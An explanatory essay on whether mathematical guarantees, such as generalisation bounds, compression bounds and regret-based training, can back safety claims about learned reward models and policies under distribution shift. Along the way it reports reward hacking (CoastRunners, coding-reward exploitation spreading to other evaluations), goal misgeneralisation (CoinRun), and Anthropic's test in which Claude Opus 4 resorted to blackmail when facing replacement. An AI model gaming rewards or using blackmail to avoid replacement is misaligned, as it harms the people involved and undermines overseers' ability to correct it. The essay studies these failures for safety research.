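# Can formal guarantees support safety claims about learned reward models and policies?

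## What would a guarantee about a learned model have to say?

Reward models and policies are the two learned components in the usual method of training AI assistants. A reward model is a function that scores outputs or actions, which developers fit to the judgements of people or of other AI systems. A policy is the rule by which an AI system chooses its outputs, and developers train it to earn high scores from the reward model. Both are produced by training, so nobody can read their code and work out how they will handle an input unlike anything in the data. A formal guarantee would be a theorem proving that the model has a certain property if certain premises hold. The question is whether any of the several kinds of theorem that researchers have proved about learning systems can justify the claim that a model will behave as intended in situations unlike its training.

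### From rated answers to a policy

Take a company that wants an assistant to answer questions well. It collects questions, has an early version of the assistant write two answers to each, and asks raters which answer they prefer. Then it fits a reward model $r$, which takes a question $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number. The standard assumption (the Bradley–Terry model, from the statistics of paired comparisons) is that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

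$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to pick either, and if one leads by 2 points, the rater picks it about 88% of the time. Fitting adjusts the parameters of $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}))$ summed over all comparisons. The data constrain the scores only for the kinds of questions and answers that raters saw. For other kinds, the score depends on how the network extrapolates.

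Next comes reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The policy $\pi$ writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's parameters towards whatever scored well. A common objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $D$ is the collection of training questions, $\pi_0$ is the policy before this stage, and the KL term measures how far the new answer probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Real pipelines are longer. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, list four typical stages for frontier systems: pre-training on raw data, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (the stage just described), and reinforcement learning against rewards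 that a program can verify.

Now suppose the company gives the same assistant a terminal, a mailbox and tasks that run for hours. The situations it meets in use will differ from those in its training. This difference is called a distribution shift, where the "distribution" is the range of possible situations and how often each comes up. A request to migrate a database, with forty intermediate decisions and no rater watching, is out of distribution because such situations were rare or absent in the training data.

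To say whether the assistant does well there, the company needs a specification, a precise statement of the behaviour or outcomes that count as acceptable. "Never modify a file outside the project folder" makes a good one. "Never mislead the user" is closer to what the company cares about, and nobody knows how to turn it into a mathematical condition. Where success comes in degrees, theorists use regret, the shortfall against the best available policy. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the expected regret of a policy $\pi$ in a situation $\theta$ as

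$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V^{R}$ is the total reward that a policy can expect under the true goal $R$, with later rewards discounted. If the best policy would complete 90% of some class of tasks and the assistant completes 70%, its regret is 0.2. The $R$ here stands for what the company actually wants. The learned $r$ is only an estimate of it.

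### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee about such a system has to fix four things:

- **The property.** For example, regret of at most 0.05, or no writes outside the project folder.
- **The situations covered.** New questions from the same source as the training questions, say, or every input of a certain form.
- **The confidence.** Either certainty once the premises hold, or a probability, such as 99% over the random draw of the training data.
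- **The premises.** That raters' choices follow the formula above, perhaps, or that training found a nearly optimal policy.

"The reward model is 95% accurate" names a property and leaves the rest blank, which makes it very easy to over-read. (The 95% is not the confidence, either. A full statement might be "at least 95% accurate on questions from this source, with confidence 99%, if the raters judged independently".)

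*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a framework for systems with quantitative safety guarantees. The framework has three parts, which are a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically the system's surroundings and how they respond to its actions, and the verifier produces the guarantee. The world model determines which situations the guarantee covers. It is also a premise, because the guarantee holds only with respect to that model. If the model omits some effect of the assistant's emails, the emails can be harmful even when the proof is correct.

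### Average case and worst case

An average-case guarantee limits the expected rate of failure, while a worst-case guarantee holds for every permitted input. Suppose a theorem established that the assistant takes a harmful action in at most one step per 1,000, on average. That may be acceptable for single answers to questions. But in a task with 1,000 tool calls, the chance of at least one harmful action is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, if failures are independent and occur at that rate. Assuming independence is probably optimistic. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of autonomous language-model systems, points out that over a long run of actions, even a small gap between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later steps before anyone detects it.

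An average also depends on how often each situation comes up. If the assistant mishandles every request to delete files but no others, and such requests make up 0.1% of its training tasks, its error rate is 0.1%. In a job where a fifth of the requests involve deletion, the same model's error rate would be 20%. A worst-case guarantee over the same set of requests would still hold in the new job, because it doesn't depend on how often each request occurs. But it is far harder to obtain, because a single bad input refutes it and someone has to define the permitted inputs and keep all others out.

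Whether a bound on average behaviour is enough depends on the stakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions cannot by themselves cause egregious harm, from high-stakes ones, where a single action might. A bound on the average is appropriate in low-stakes settings. In high-stakes settings it is weak support for a safety claim, and weaker still if someone is attacking the system. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Learning Theory* warns that average-case arguments give little assurance when an attacker can force a model into rare, unsafe states.

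### The chain behind a safety claim

Even a flawless theorem covers only part of what the company wants to claim. To argue that its assistant is safe on long tasks, it needs all of the following:

1. The reward captures what people want.
2. The policy has learned to pursue what the reward captures.
3. The policy still does so in new situations.
4. The errors that remain are tolerable.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated context) that takes nearly the same form. They imagine a research agent inside an AI company. Its developers train it by having two AI systems debate and a human judge decide who is right. For the argument to work, training must have reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could do much better by changing strategy. A system at that equilibrium must make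 mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, and continued training must keep that fraction small during use. The setting must also be one where that many mistakes cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can currently make a strong argument of this kind.

A theorem usually supports one claim in the chain and assumes the others. A generalisation bound, which limits a model's average error on new data from the same source, can support a claim about how well the reward model predicts raters' choices, but not about whether the raters were right. The whole chain is also less certain than each claim in it. If each of the four claims has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 66%.

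A flawed reward breaks the chain at the top. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which Amodei and colleagues trained a policy to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. They used the in-game score as the reward, assuming that it reflected progress in the race. The policy learned to circle and collect points without finishing the course, and it scored 20% higher on average than human players. For the assistant, the corresponding worry is that raters may reward answers for looking correct, a risk that *Trustworthy Agentic AI* raises for language-model agents in general.

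A flawed reward on one task may cause misbehavior on others. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that language models that learned to exploit flawed rewards on coding tasks then misbehaved on unrelated evaluations. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, have partly reproduced that work with public code and models. The independence assumption behind the 66% is therefore doubtful.

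### CoinRun: a correct reward and the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the chain can also break when the reward is exactly right. They used CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels. A character starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The researchers trained a policy for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right end, next to a wall.

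The policy became good at this. The researchers then changed only the coin's position, putting it at a random reachable spot. The policy still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the training score could not distinguish them, and neither could a score on new levels of the same kind. The method's inductive bias, its tendency to pick some of the functions that fit the data over others, determined which one the model learned, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

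Further tests turned up something odder. The training algorithm also fits a critic, a second function that estimates future reward, and its estimates were highest at the end wall whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the policy ran straight through it in all 114 trials, away from the place to which the critic gave the highest value. One training run had produced two different wrong goals. (The policy was not wholly blind to the coin, to be fair. It missed it somewhat less often than a policy would for which the coin was invisible.)

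This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy that behaved well in training competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. The competence distinguishes it from ordinary failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that the usual remedies can backfire here, because a policy that plans better towards the wrong goal does more harm. One could in principle tell it apart from the CoastRunners problem by measuring reward, since the boat scored highly while it misbehaved, whereas the CoinRun policy received little reward once the coin had moved. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that the two problems can occur together. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) collects examples of the CoinRun type from deep learning systems in several domains, all with correct specifications.

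A theorem that a policy "pursues the intended goal" would need a formal definition of pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues proposed one as part of their definition of goal misgeneralisation. They consider the path that a policy follows in the new environment and calculate its probability under two assumptions. The first is that something was optimising one of a range of possible rewards, and the second is that the policy was a fixed rule from observations to actions with no goal behind it. If the path is more probable under the first assumption and the true reward is low, the policy has misgeneralised its goal. This worked in a small grid world, but they concede that in large environments the calculation quickly becomes intractable and a useful list of candidate goals is hard to define.

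### What researchers have found since

A proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows why ordinary training permits the CoinRun failure. Call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal (go right) falls short of the optimum for the true goal by more than $C$. On all other levels, assume that any policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Let a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels be distinguishing, and a larger fraction $\beta$ of the levels in use, and scale total reward to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that is optimal for the proxy on every level loses at most 1 on distinguishing levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. Real training stops within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can stop at such a policy, which can then lose more than $\beta C$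 on average in use. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.5$, a policy that loses at most 0.01 in training can lose more than 0.45 in use.

Their alternative replaces the average with a worst case. An adversary picks the levels on which the policy's regret is greatest, and training minimises that regret. Because the policy can see which level it is in, some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this optimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on each level, and so under any mixture of levels that it meets in use. This guarantee of good behaviour under distribution shift holds with certainty, provided that training comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, developers can train on distinguishing levels, and the reward signal is correct on those levels. It covers new mixtures of a fixed set of levels, but not kinds of level outside that set.

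The premise about training did not hold in experiments. In two of three small grid worlds, ordinary training misgeneralised unless roughly 10% or more of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues had found a great improvement with 2% in CoinRun. Regret-based methods generally worked with smaller fractions, but most of them still failed when distinguishing levels became rare enough, and in one environment a poor estimate of regret made one of them perform worse than ordinary training.

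Other work studies which goal a policy learns when several fit its training. Brown and Young trained policies in one or two stages to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, then offered each policy a choice between two objects in 276 test environments. In about 90% of held-out cases, a single score per object predicted which of the two the policy would reach more often. Shape tended to matter more than colour, and goals from the first stage persisted after the second. These are toy mazes, but if anything similar holds for the assistant, its last round of training is a poor guide to its goals.

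Language models can also fail in this way, at least when they are deliberately built to. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on label A alone then raised accuracy with that label from 0.40 to 0.63, but lowered accuracy on the same questions with label B from 0.40 to zero. If the model is a mixture $\sum_i w_i \pi_i$ of fixed policies with adjustable weights, the training objective is $\sum_i w_i r_i$, where $r_i$ is the average reward of policy $i$ on the training tasks. Gradient ascent then drives the weight of every policy with less than the highest $r_i$ to zero, regardless of how the policies behave on other tasks. The experiment shows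 that this failure is possible, but not how often such mixtures arise without being deliberately created.

The running example has happened in one of Anthropic's tests, where a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and has an opportunity to do harm. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's account of its work on the problem, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic's two main hypotheses were that faulty rewards had encouraged the behaviour, or that it came from pre-training and later training had failed to discourage it. The company now largely blames the latter. Almost all of the alignment training for Claude 4 used ordinary chat without tools, which had been enough for models used mostly for chat.

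Chat training sometimes does carry over. Anthropic also reports that fine-tuning on simple one-turn conversations can improve behaviour in the email test when it follows an added stage called model spec midtraining. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on that test, but the score covers only the situations in the test, and developers keep meeting others. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a model for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures.

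## What do generalisation bounds prove, and what happens when the data change?

The simplest generalisation bound needs only a fresh set of ratings. Suppose the company has finished its reward model and then pays raters for $n$ new comparisons from the same source as the old ones. Give the model a 1 whenever it ranks two answers the opposite way from the rater, and a 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the measured error $\hat R$. The true error $R$ is the value that the average would approach with unlimited comparisons. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963 about averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, limits the chance of a large gap between them:

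$$P\big(|\hat R - R| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$, the chance of being wrong that the company will accept, and solve for $t$:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 comparisons and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives $t = \sqrt{3.69/20{,}000} \approx 0.0136$. If the measured error is 30%, then with 95% confidence the true error lies between about 28.6% and 31.4%.

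The margin does not depend on the size of the network, so a reward model with seven billion weights gets the same margin as a linear formula. The margin holds if the comparisons are independent, they come from the source the claim is about, and the developers settled on the model before seeing them, all of which a company can arrange.

### Bounding a model by its own training data

Researchers develop bounds that use the training data because new labels are expensive, especially expert safety labels, and because theorists want to know why trained networks work on new data at all. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to the training data, because training fits the model to that data. For example, if a million "reward models" that merely flip coins are all tested on the same 20 comparisons, there is about a 60% chance that at least one gets a perfect score, even though its true error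 is 50%.

The standard repair is to divide the permitted chance of failure among all the models that training could have produced. Before seeing the data, give each candidate $h$ a share $P(h)$, with the shares adding up to at most 1. Then apply the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality to each candidate with its own allowance of $\delta P(h)$. The chance that the bound fails for any candidate at all is at most the sum of the allowances, which is at most $\delta$. So with confidence $1-\delta$, for every candidate at once,

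$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of training examples. Because the bound covers every candidate, it covers whichever one training picks.

A real network with seven billion weights of 16 bits each has 112 billion bits, so there are $2^{112{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ candidates. If they all get equal shares, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is about $7.8 \times 10^{10}$. With a million training comparisons, the square root comes to about 197. The theorem then guarantees that the error rate is at most 197. Such a bound is called vacuous, because an error rate can never exceed 1. The company would need about 39 billion comparisons to bring the penalty below 1.

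More refined classical measures of a model class's flexibility, the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, do no better on large language models. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes this largely to the number of parameters. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) trained ordinary image networks on randomly assigned labels, and the networks fitted them perfectly. A class of models that can fit random labels can achieve zero training error without learning anything, so a bound that depends only on the class has to allow for that outcome. In *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed cases in which gradient descent finds a classifier with a tiny test error, yet any bound that limits the gap between training and test error uniformly over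 a set of classifiers stays close to 1, even when the set contains only classifiers that gradient descent finds.

### How compression helps

The way around this is to give candidates unequal shares. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") allows any division of the shares, called a prior, that does not depend on the data. If the learner outputs a probability distribution over models, the KL divergence between that distribution and the prior replaces $\ln(1/P(h))$. The two are equal when the distribution puts all its probability on one model.

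A useful prior assigns a model a probability of roughly $2^{-C}$, where $C$ is the number of bits in its compressed description, so models with short descriptions get a small penalty. The description may consist of just the changes to a starting network, as long as that network does not depend on the training data. The penalty therefore depends on how briefly we can describe what the network learned, rather than on how many weights it has.

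*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first generalisation bounds for language models that were better than guessing. The team pre-trained GPT-2 models, the smallest with 124 million weights, so that a far smaller set of numbers determined everything the network learned. For the smallest model, the bound on the error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) was 96.41%, against 99.99% for random guessing. In bits per token, where a lower score means the model gave more probability to the token that came next, the bound was 12.12, against 15.62 for guessing. These guarantees are weak, and so is the model, which often wrote ungrammatical text. The same network trained in the ordinary way scored 4.35 bits per token on held-out text, but its bound was 70.76, which is worse than guessing.

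Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, obtained much better bounds by changing what was bounded. They counted single tokens as data points, where earlier work had counted whole documents. This gave them 1.2 trillion data points, enough to offset the bits needed to describe a full-sized model with its weights rounded to 2 bits. For LLaMA2-7B, the bounds were 4.28 bits per token, compared with 14.97 for random guessing, and 47.50% next-token error. The bounds for LLaMA2-70B were looser, at 6.39 bits per token and 58.26% error, because a larger model takes more bits to describe.

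The bound limits a model's average loss when every passage in the corpus is cut off at some point and the next token is drawn afresh from the process that generated the text. It doesn't cover passages outside the corpus. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this and argue, as a partial defence, that many different tokens can follow most passages, so a model cannot do well on redrawn tokens by memorising. They also found that an estimate of this average loss had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks across GPT-2 models of different sizes. This is encouraging, but the correlation covers only a few models and is not part of the theorem.

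Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the bound on the same quantity. The main penalty in the 2024 bound grows with the square root of $\mathcal C$, the number of bits in the model divided by the number of training tokens. Theirs grows with $\mathcal C$ itself, which is smaller than its square root when $\mathcal C$ is below 1. In their typical example, with 20 training tokens per weight and 3 bits per weight, the expected loss is guaranteed to exceed the training loss by at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound on the expected loss is about 3.8 nats. It would be vacuous near 11 nats, the loss from guessing uniformly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8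 nats to choosing among about 45.

*Requential Coding* (2026) describes a way to compress models using training data that models generate. This method gives tighter generalisation bounds than rounding the weights, except for small models trained on an unusually large amount of data, and the bounds improve as models grow.

So generalisation theory can now give non-vacuous bounds for large networks. But the main difficulty for a safety claim has always been that these bounds only concern how well a model predicts text, so a model gets credit for accurately predicting the next line of a blackmail letter. Finzi and colleagues themselves suggest that a bound on the quality of the text models generate may be more relevant.

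### Bounds for judges and policies

Two papers from 2026 come closer to the company's problem. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) studied models that read a prompt and a response and classify the response as safe or unsafe. Such a judge does a similar job to a reward model, though it is not quite one. They fine-tuned existing safety judges with up to 8 billion weights by adjusting very few numbers. The smallest adaptation of an 8-billion-weight judge takes 80 bits, made up of a 2-bit number for each of 32 layers and one shared 16-bit scale.

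With that description length and about 11 bits of overhead, the formula above gives a penalty of 20 percentage points for 792 labelled examples, the size of Lamb and colleagues' smallest benchmark. For the 300,567 examples in their largest, a public dataset called BeaverTails, the penalty is 1 point. A standard fine-tuning method called LoRA produced descriptions of 0.8 million to 28 million bits on BeaverTails, for which the penalty would be 96 to 570 points. Using their own, somewhat tighter formula, Lamb and colleagues certify at 95% confidence that the compact judges misclassify at most 16.9% to 22.6% of BeaverTails responses, depending on the base model. For standard LoRA, the certified limit is 100%, although its actual test error is 2.1 to 6.7 points lower than that of the compact judges.

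At that sample size, most of the certified 17% to 23% is the judges' observed error, so a better theorem would not lower it much. The certificate is also valid only if the base model does not depend on the certification data. BeaverTails has been public since 2023, so anyone relying on the certificate needs some assurance that the base model's developers did not train on it. The certificate applies to one fixed generator, so the company has to compute a new certificate if it changes the system prompt, the sampling settings, the mix of user requests or the model that writes the responses.

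*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds the expected reward of policies trained on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. A policy samples its answers with probabilities that depend on its weights, so the earlier proofs do not apply directly. The paper therefore draws all the random numbers in advance, so that the question, the weights and those numbers fully determine the answer, and the usual argument applies. Sampling $n$ answers per question multiplies the penalty by $1 + 1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.1 for 100 answers.

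The proof does not restrict how developers find the final model, so Zhu and colleagues can first train a large "teacher" update with no size limit. They then train a second copy of the model to imitate the teacher through a tiny update, and only this second update counts towards the penalty. The tiny update was on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's and kept 84–97% of the performance of standard fine-tuning. The resulting accuracy bounds are within 6–11% of the models' actual accuracy.

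The theorem extends to multi-step tasks if the environment responds deterministically or at random with fixed probabilities. It excludes live tools and any environment that changes between training and use. An assistant with a mailbox and a terminal on the open internet uses live tools in a changing environment, so the theorem does not cover it.

If a company can afford 10,000 fresh labels, a plain Hoeffding bound is hard to improve on. Compression bounds are worth the extra effort when labels are scarce or when the aim is to explain why learning works.

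### A bound for preference learning

Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO treats the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training as an implicit reward. The policy gets a comparison right if this reward is higher for the preferred answer.

Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, prove a bound for this method that takes the course of training into account. They suppose that the data express $K$ values, such as being risk-averse, with two clusters of examples for each value, one in agreement and one opposed. With $Q$ examples in each cluster, the error on new comparisons after a certain amount of training is at most

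$$2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}.$$

With ten values, this equals 75 at $Q = 500$, about 0.055 at $Q = 875$ and 0.0045 at $Q = 1{,}000$, so the guarantee goes from meaningless to strong as $Q$ increases by a few hundred examples. The required number of examples per value grows only with the logarithm of the number of values, which would help with training on many values at once.

The assumptions are strong. Each cluster must be Gaussian in the model's internal representation, with a typical radius of at most about 7% of its distance from the midpoint between the pair. The directions for different values must be at right angles (an extension allows approximately right angles), and the analysis covers training only the model's last layer. Im and Li checked the geometry on real models with a dataset of personality statements, and it roughly matched their assumptions after they subtracted a component that all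 the statements share.

The stated confidence is a bigger problem. The theorem holds with probability at least $1 - 8KQ^{9/4}\exp(-\min(c\sqrt{Q}/5,\, Q^{3/4}/256))$ for some constant $c$. With ten values, that expression is negative until $Q$ passes roughly 160,000, whatever $c$ is, so this simplified version of the theorem guarantees nothing at 875 examples per value. An appendix has a more refined version. The logarithmic law may well describe how DPO behaves, and experiments in the paper support it. The theorem also requires new examples to come from the same clusters as the old ones, so it doesn't cover a value that was absent from training.

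### When the new situations come from elsewhere

Every bound so far requires that the new data come from the same distribution as the old. What remains if they don't?

Call the training distribution $S$ and the distribution in use $T$. The total variation distance between them, $\mathrm{TV}(S,T)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. Since an error rate is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, it can't rise by more than this distance:

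$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + \mathrm{TV}(S,T).$$

Requests to delete files, the only ones the assistant mishandles, rose from 0.1% of tasks in training to 20% in the new job. If the two mixes are otherwise alike, the distance between them is 0.199, and the bound on the new error rate is 0.1% plus 19.9%, or 20%. The true rate is also 20%, so nobody can tighten the inequality without further assumptions.

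The distance is usually very large. If a program can tell transcripts of the new job from training transcripts 99% of the time, given equal numbers of each, the distance is at least 0.98. A new date in the system prompt would be enough to let a program do this, because the distance counts every detectable difference, whether or not it affects the model's behaviour.

Differences that look harmless sometimes matter. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, trained models to answer questions about images, then changed the prompt template while keeping its meaning. On a set of pathology questions, reinforcement learning had raised one model's accuracy from 43.0% to 48.1%. With the new templates, the trained model scored 41.4% and the original model 42.4%, so the gain disappeared. They also prove that the training objective permits such failures.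 In their example, two policies behave identically on every answer format used in training, so both are optimal there. Given a new format, one follows the instructions and the other keeps using an old format. If the new format makes up 30% of requests in use, the two policies' average rewards differ by 30% of the reward range.

A more discriminating bound counts only the differences that the models under consideration could react to. It comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, and concerns models that sort inputs into two kinds, such as acceptable and unacceptable actions. For every model $h$ in a class $H$,

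$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + \tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

- $R_S(h)$ is the error on the training distribution, which the company can estimate with the methods above.
- $\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)$ is a discrepancy. Take two models from the class and note how often they disagree with each other under $S$ and how often under $T$. The discrepancy is the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs of models. Estimating it takes inputs from the new job but no labels, because it compares models only with one another.
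- $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $R_S(h') + R_T(h')$ that any single model $h'$ in the class achieves. It is small if one rule works well in both places.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the model that attains $\lambda$. Wherever $h$ is wrong under $T$, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $R_T(h)$ is at most $R_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement under $T$. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement under $S$ plus the discrepancy. Under $S$, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most $R_S(h) + R_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

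If the training error is 5%, the discrepancy 10% and $\lambda$ 4%, the error in the new job is at most 19%. If $\lambda$ is 40% instead, the limit is 55%. The company cannot tell which limit applies, because $\lambda$ includes an error rate under $T$, which nobody can measure without correct labels from the new job.

Suppose that in training, every requested deletion was acceptable and was of a temporary file. In the new job, users ask the assistant to delete files that other people still need. The rules "acceptable if requested" and "acceptable if temporary" agree throughout training but disagree in the new job. If the class contains both rules, the discrepancy is large, as it would be with "get the coin" and "go right" in CoinRun. A smaller class with only one of the rules may have no discrepancy, but then $\lambda$ is large if the missing rule was the right one. Unlabelled transcripts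 of the new job are the same whichever rule is right. Large neural networks can represent nearly any pair of rules that differ only on the new inputs, so the discrepancy for them is likely to be almost as large as the total variation distance.

### Impossibility results, and assumptions that avoid them

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that a better theorem could not, in general, do without these terms. In its setting, a learner has labelled data from the old distribution and unlabelled data from the new one. Three assumptions might help it: the two input distributions are similar (their discrepancy is small), some model in the class does well on both, and the correct label for any given input is the same in both (covariate shift). If either of the first two fails, the other two assumptions together do not guarantee success.

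The no-free-lunch theorems are cruder and more general. *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) considers error on inputs outside the training set, averaged over all possible labellings of those inputs. If there are two possible labels and each labelling counts equally, the training data give no information about the unseen labels, so every learning algorithm gets half of them wrong on average, the same as random guessing.

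The theorem is easy to overstate, because nobody believes that all labellings are equally likely. The compression bounds work because text is full of regularities. Lotfi and colleagues tested this in their 2023 paper by shuffling the order of the tokens in each training sequence, and their bound on next-token error became vacuous. The theorem still shows that any guarantee about unseen inputs has to rest on an assumption about their true labels or about how the learner handles them. The UK AI Security Institute argues that in practice a network's inductive bias, more than its training loss, governs how it behaves on new distributions.

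Labels from the new distribution remove the need for such an assumption. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of their bound for this case in which the compression penalty disappears, again leaving Hoeffding's inequality, provided that the developers chose the model without looking at the new labels. A thousand labelled tasks from the new job are enough to estimate the success rate to within about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence. This is by far the most practical remedy, but the company has to know what the new job will be and collect a fair sample of it before relying on the result. The method therefore doesn't help with situations that the company failed to foresee.

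Another route is to train the model to ignore differences that should not matter. Tang and colleagues show that if a policy gives nearly the same distribution of answers to any two prompts with the same meaning, with an average KL divergence of at most $\varepsilon$ between the two distributions, then its average reward on such pairs differs by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ of the reward range, which is 10% for $\varepsilon = 0.02$. Their training method cut the average loss of accuracy under reworded prompts from about 3% to at most 1%. They do not claim that the method certifies the KL condition, which covers only a listed pool of rewordings. Someone also has to decide which prompts mean the same thing, which is easy for a change of template but much harder for a chat question and a forty-step database migration. Other proposals change what the learner does, for instance by letting it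 decline to act on unfamiliar inputs.

A guarantee is also restored if correct labels stay the same and no kind of input is more than $W$ times as common in use as in training. In that case, $R_T(h) \le W \cdot R_S(h)$. In the deletion example, $W$ is 200, so the bound is 200 times 0.1%, which is again 20%. If some inputs in use never occurred in training, $W$ is infinite. Optimising a policy against a reward model can increase $W$ very quickly, because the policy shifts towards the highest-scoring answers, however rare they were among the comparisons.

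## Does an accurate reward model guarantee a good policy?

Training a policy against a reward model also causes a distribution shift, because it moves the policy towards answers that score highly. These include answers the reward model overrates as well as good ones, so the reward model makes mistakes more often on the new answers than on those it was trained on.

The effect is easiest to see in best-of-$N$ sampling, where the assistant writes $N$ answers to a question and the company keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the reward model scores every answer correctly except one, which has a true reward of 0 but gets the top score of 1. This answer makes up 1 in 10,000 of the answers in the reward model's data. With $N = 1$, users see it 0.01% of the time. With $N = 100$ they see it 1% of the time, and with $N = 10{,}000$ about 63% of the time. A fresh test set of 10,000 answers from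 the same source as the reward model's data has a 37% chance of not containing it.

### The reward-shift bound

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on the damage (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Let $r$ be the learned reward and $r^*$ the true one, both between 0 and 1, and let $e = r - r^*$ be the error. Let $P$ be the distribution of questions and answers behind the reward model's data, and $Q$ the distribution that the policy produces in use. The ratio $w = Q/P$ says how many times more common each question and answer has become. An average under $Q$ is the same as an average under $P$ in which every case counts $w$ times, so

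$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] - \mathbb{E}_Q[r^*] = \mathbb{E}_Q[e] = \mathbb{E}_P[w\,e].$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_Q[r] - \mathbb{E}_Q[r^*]\big| \;\le\; \underbrace{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]}}_{C} \;\cdot\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[e^2]}.$$

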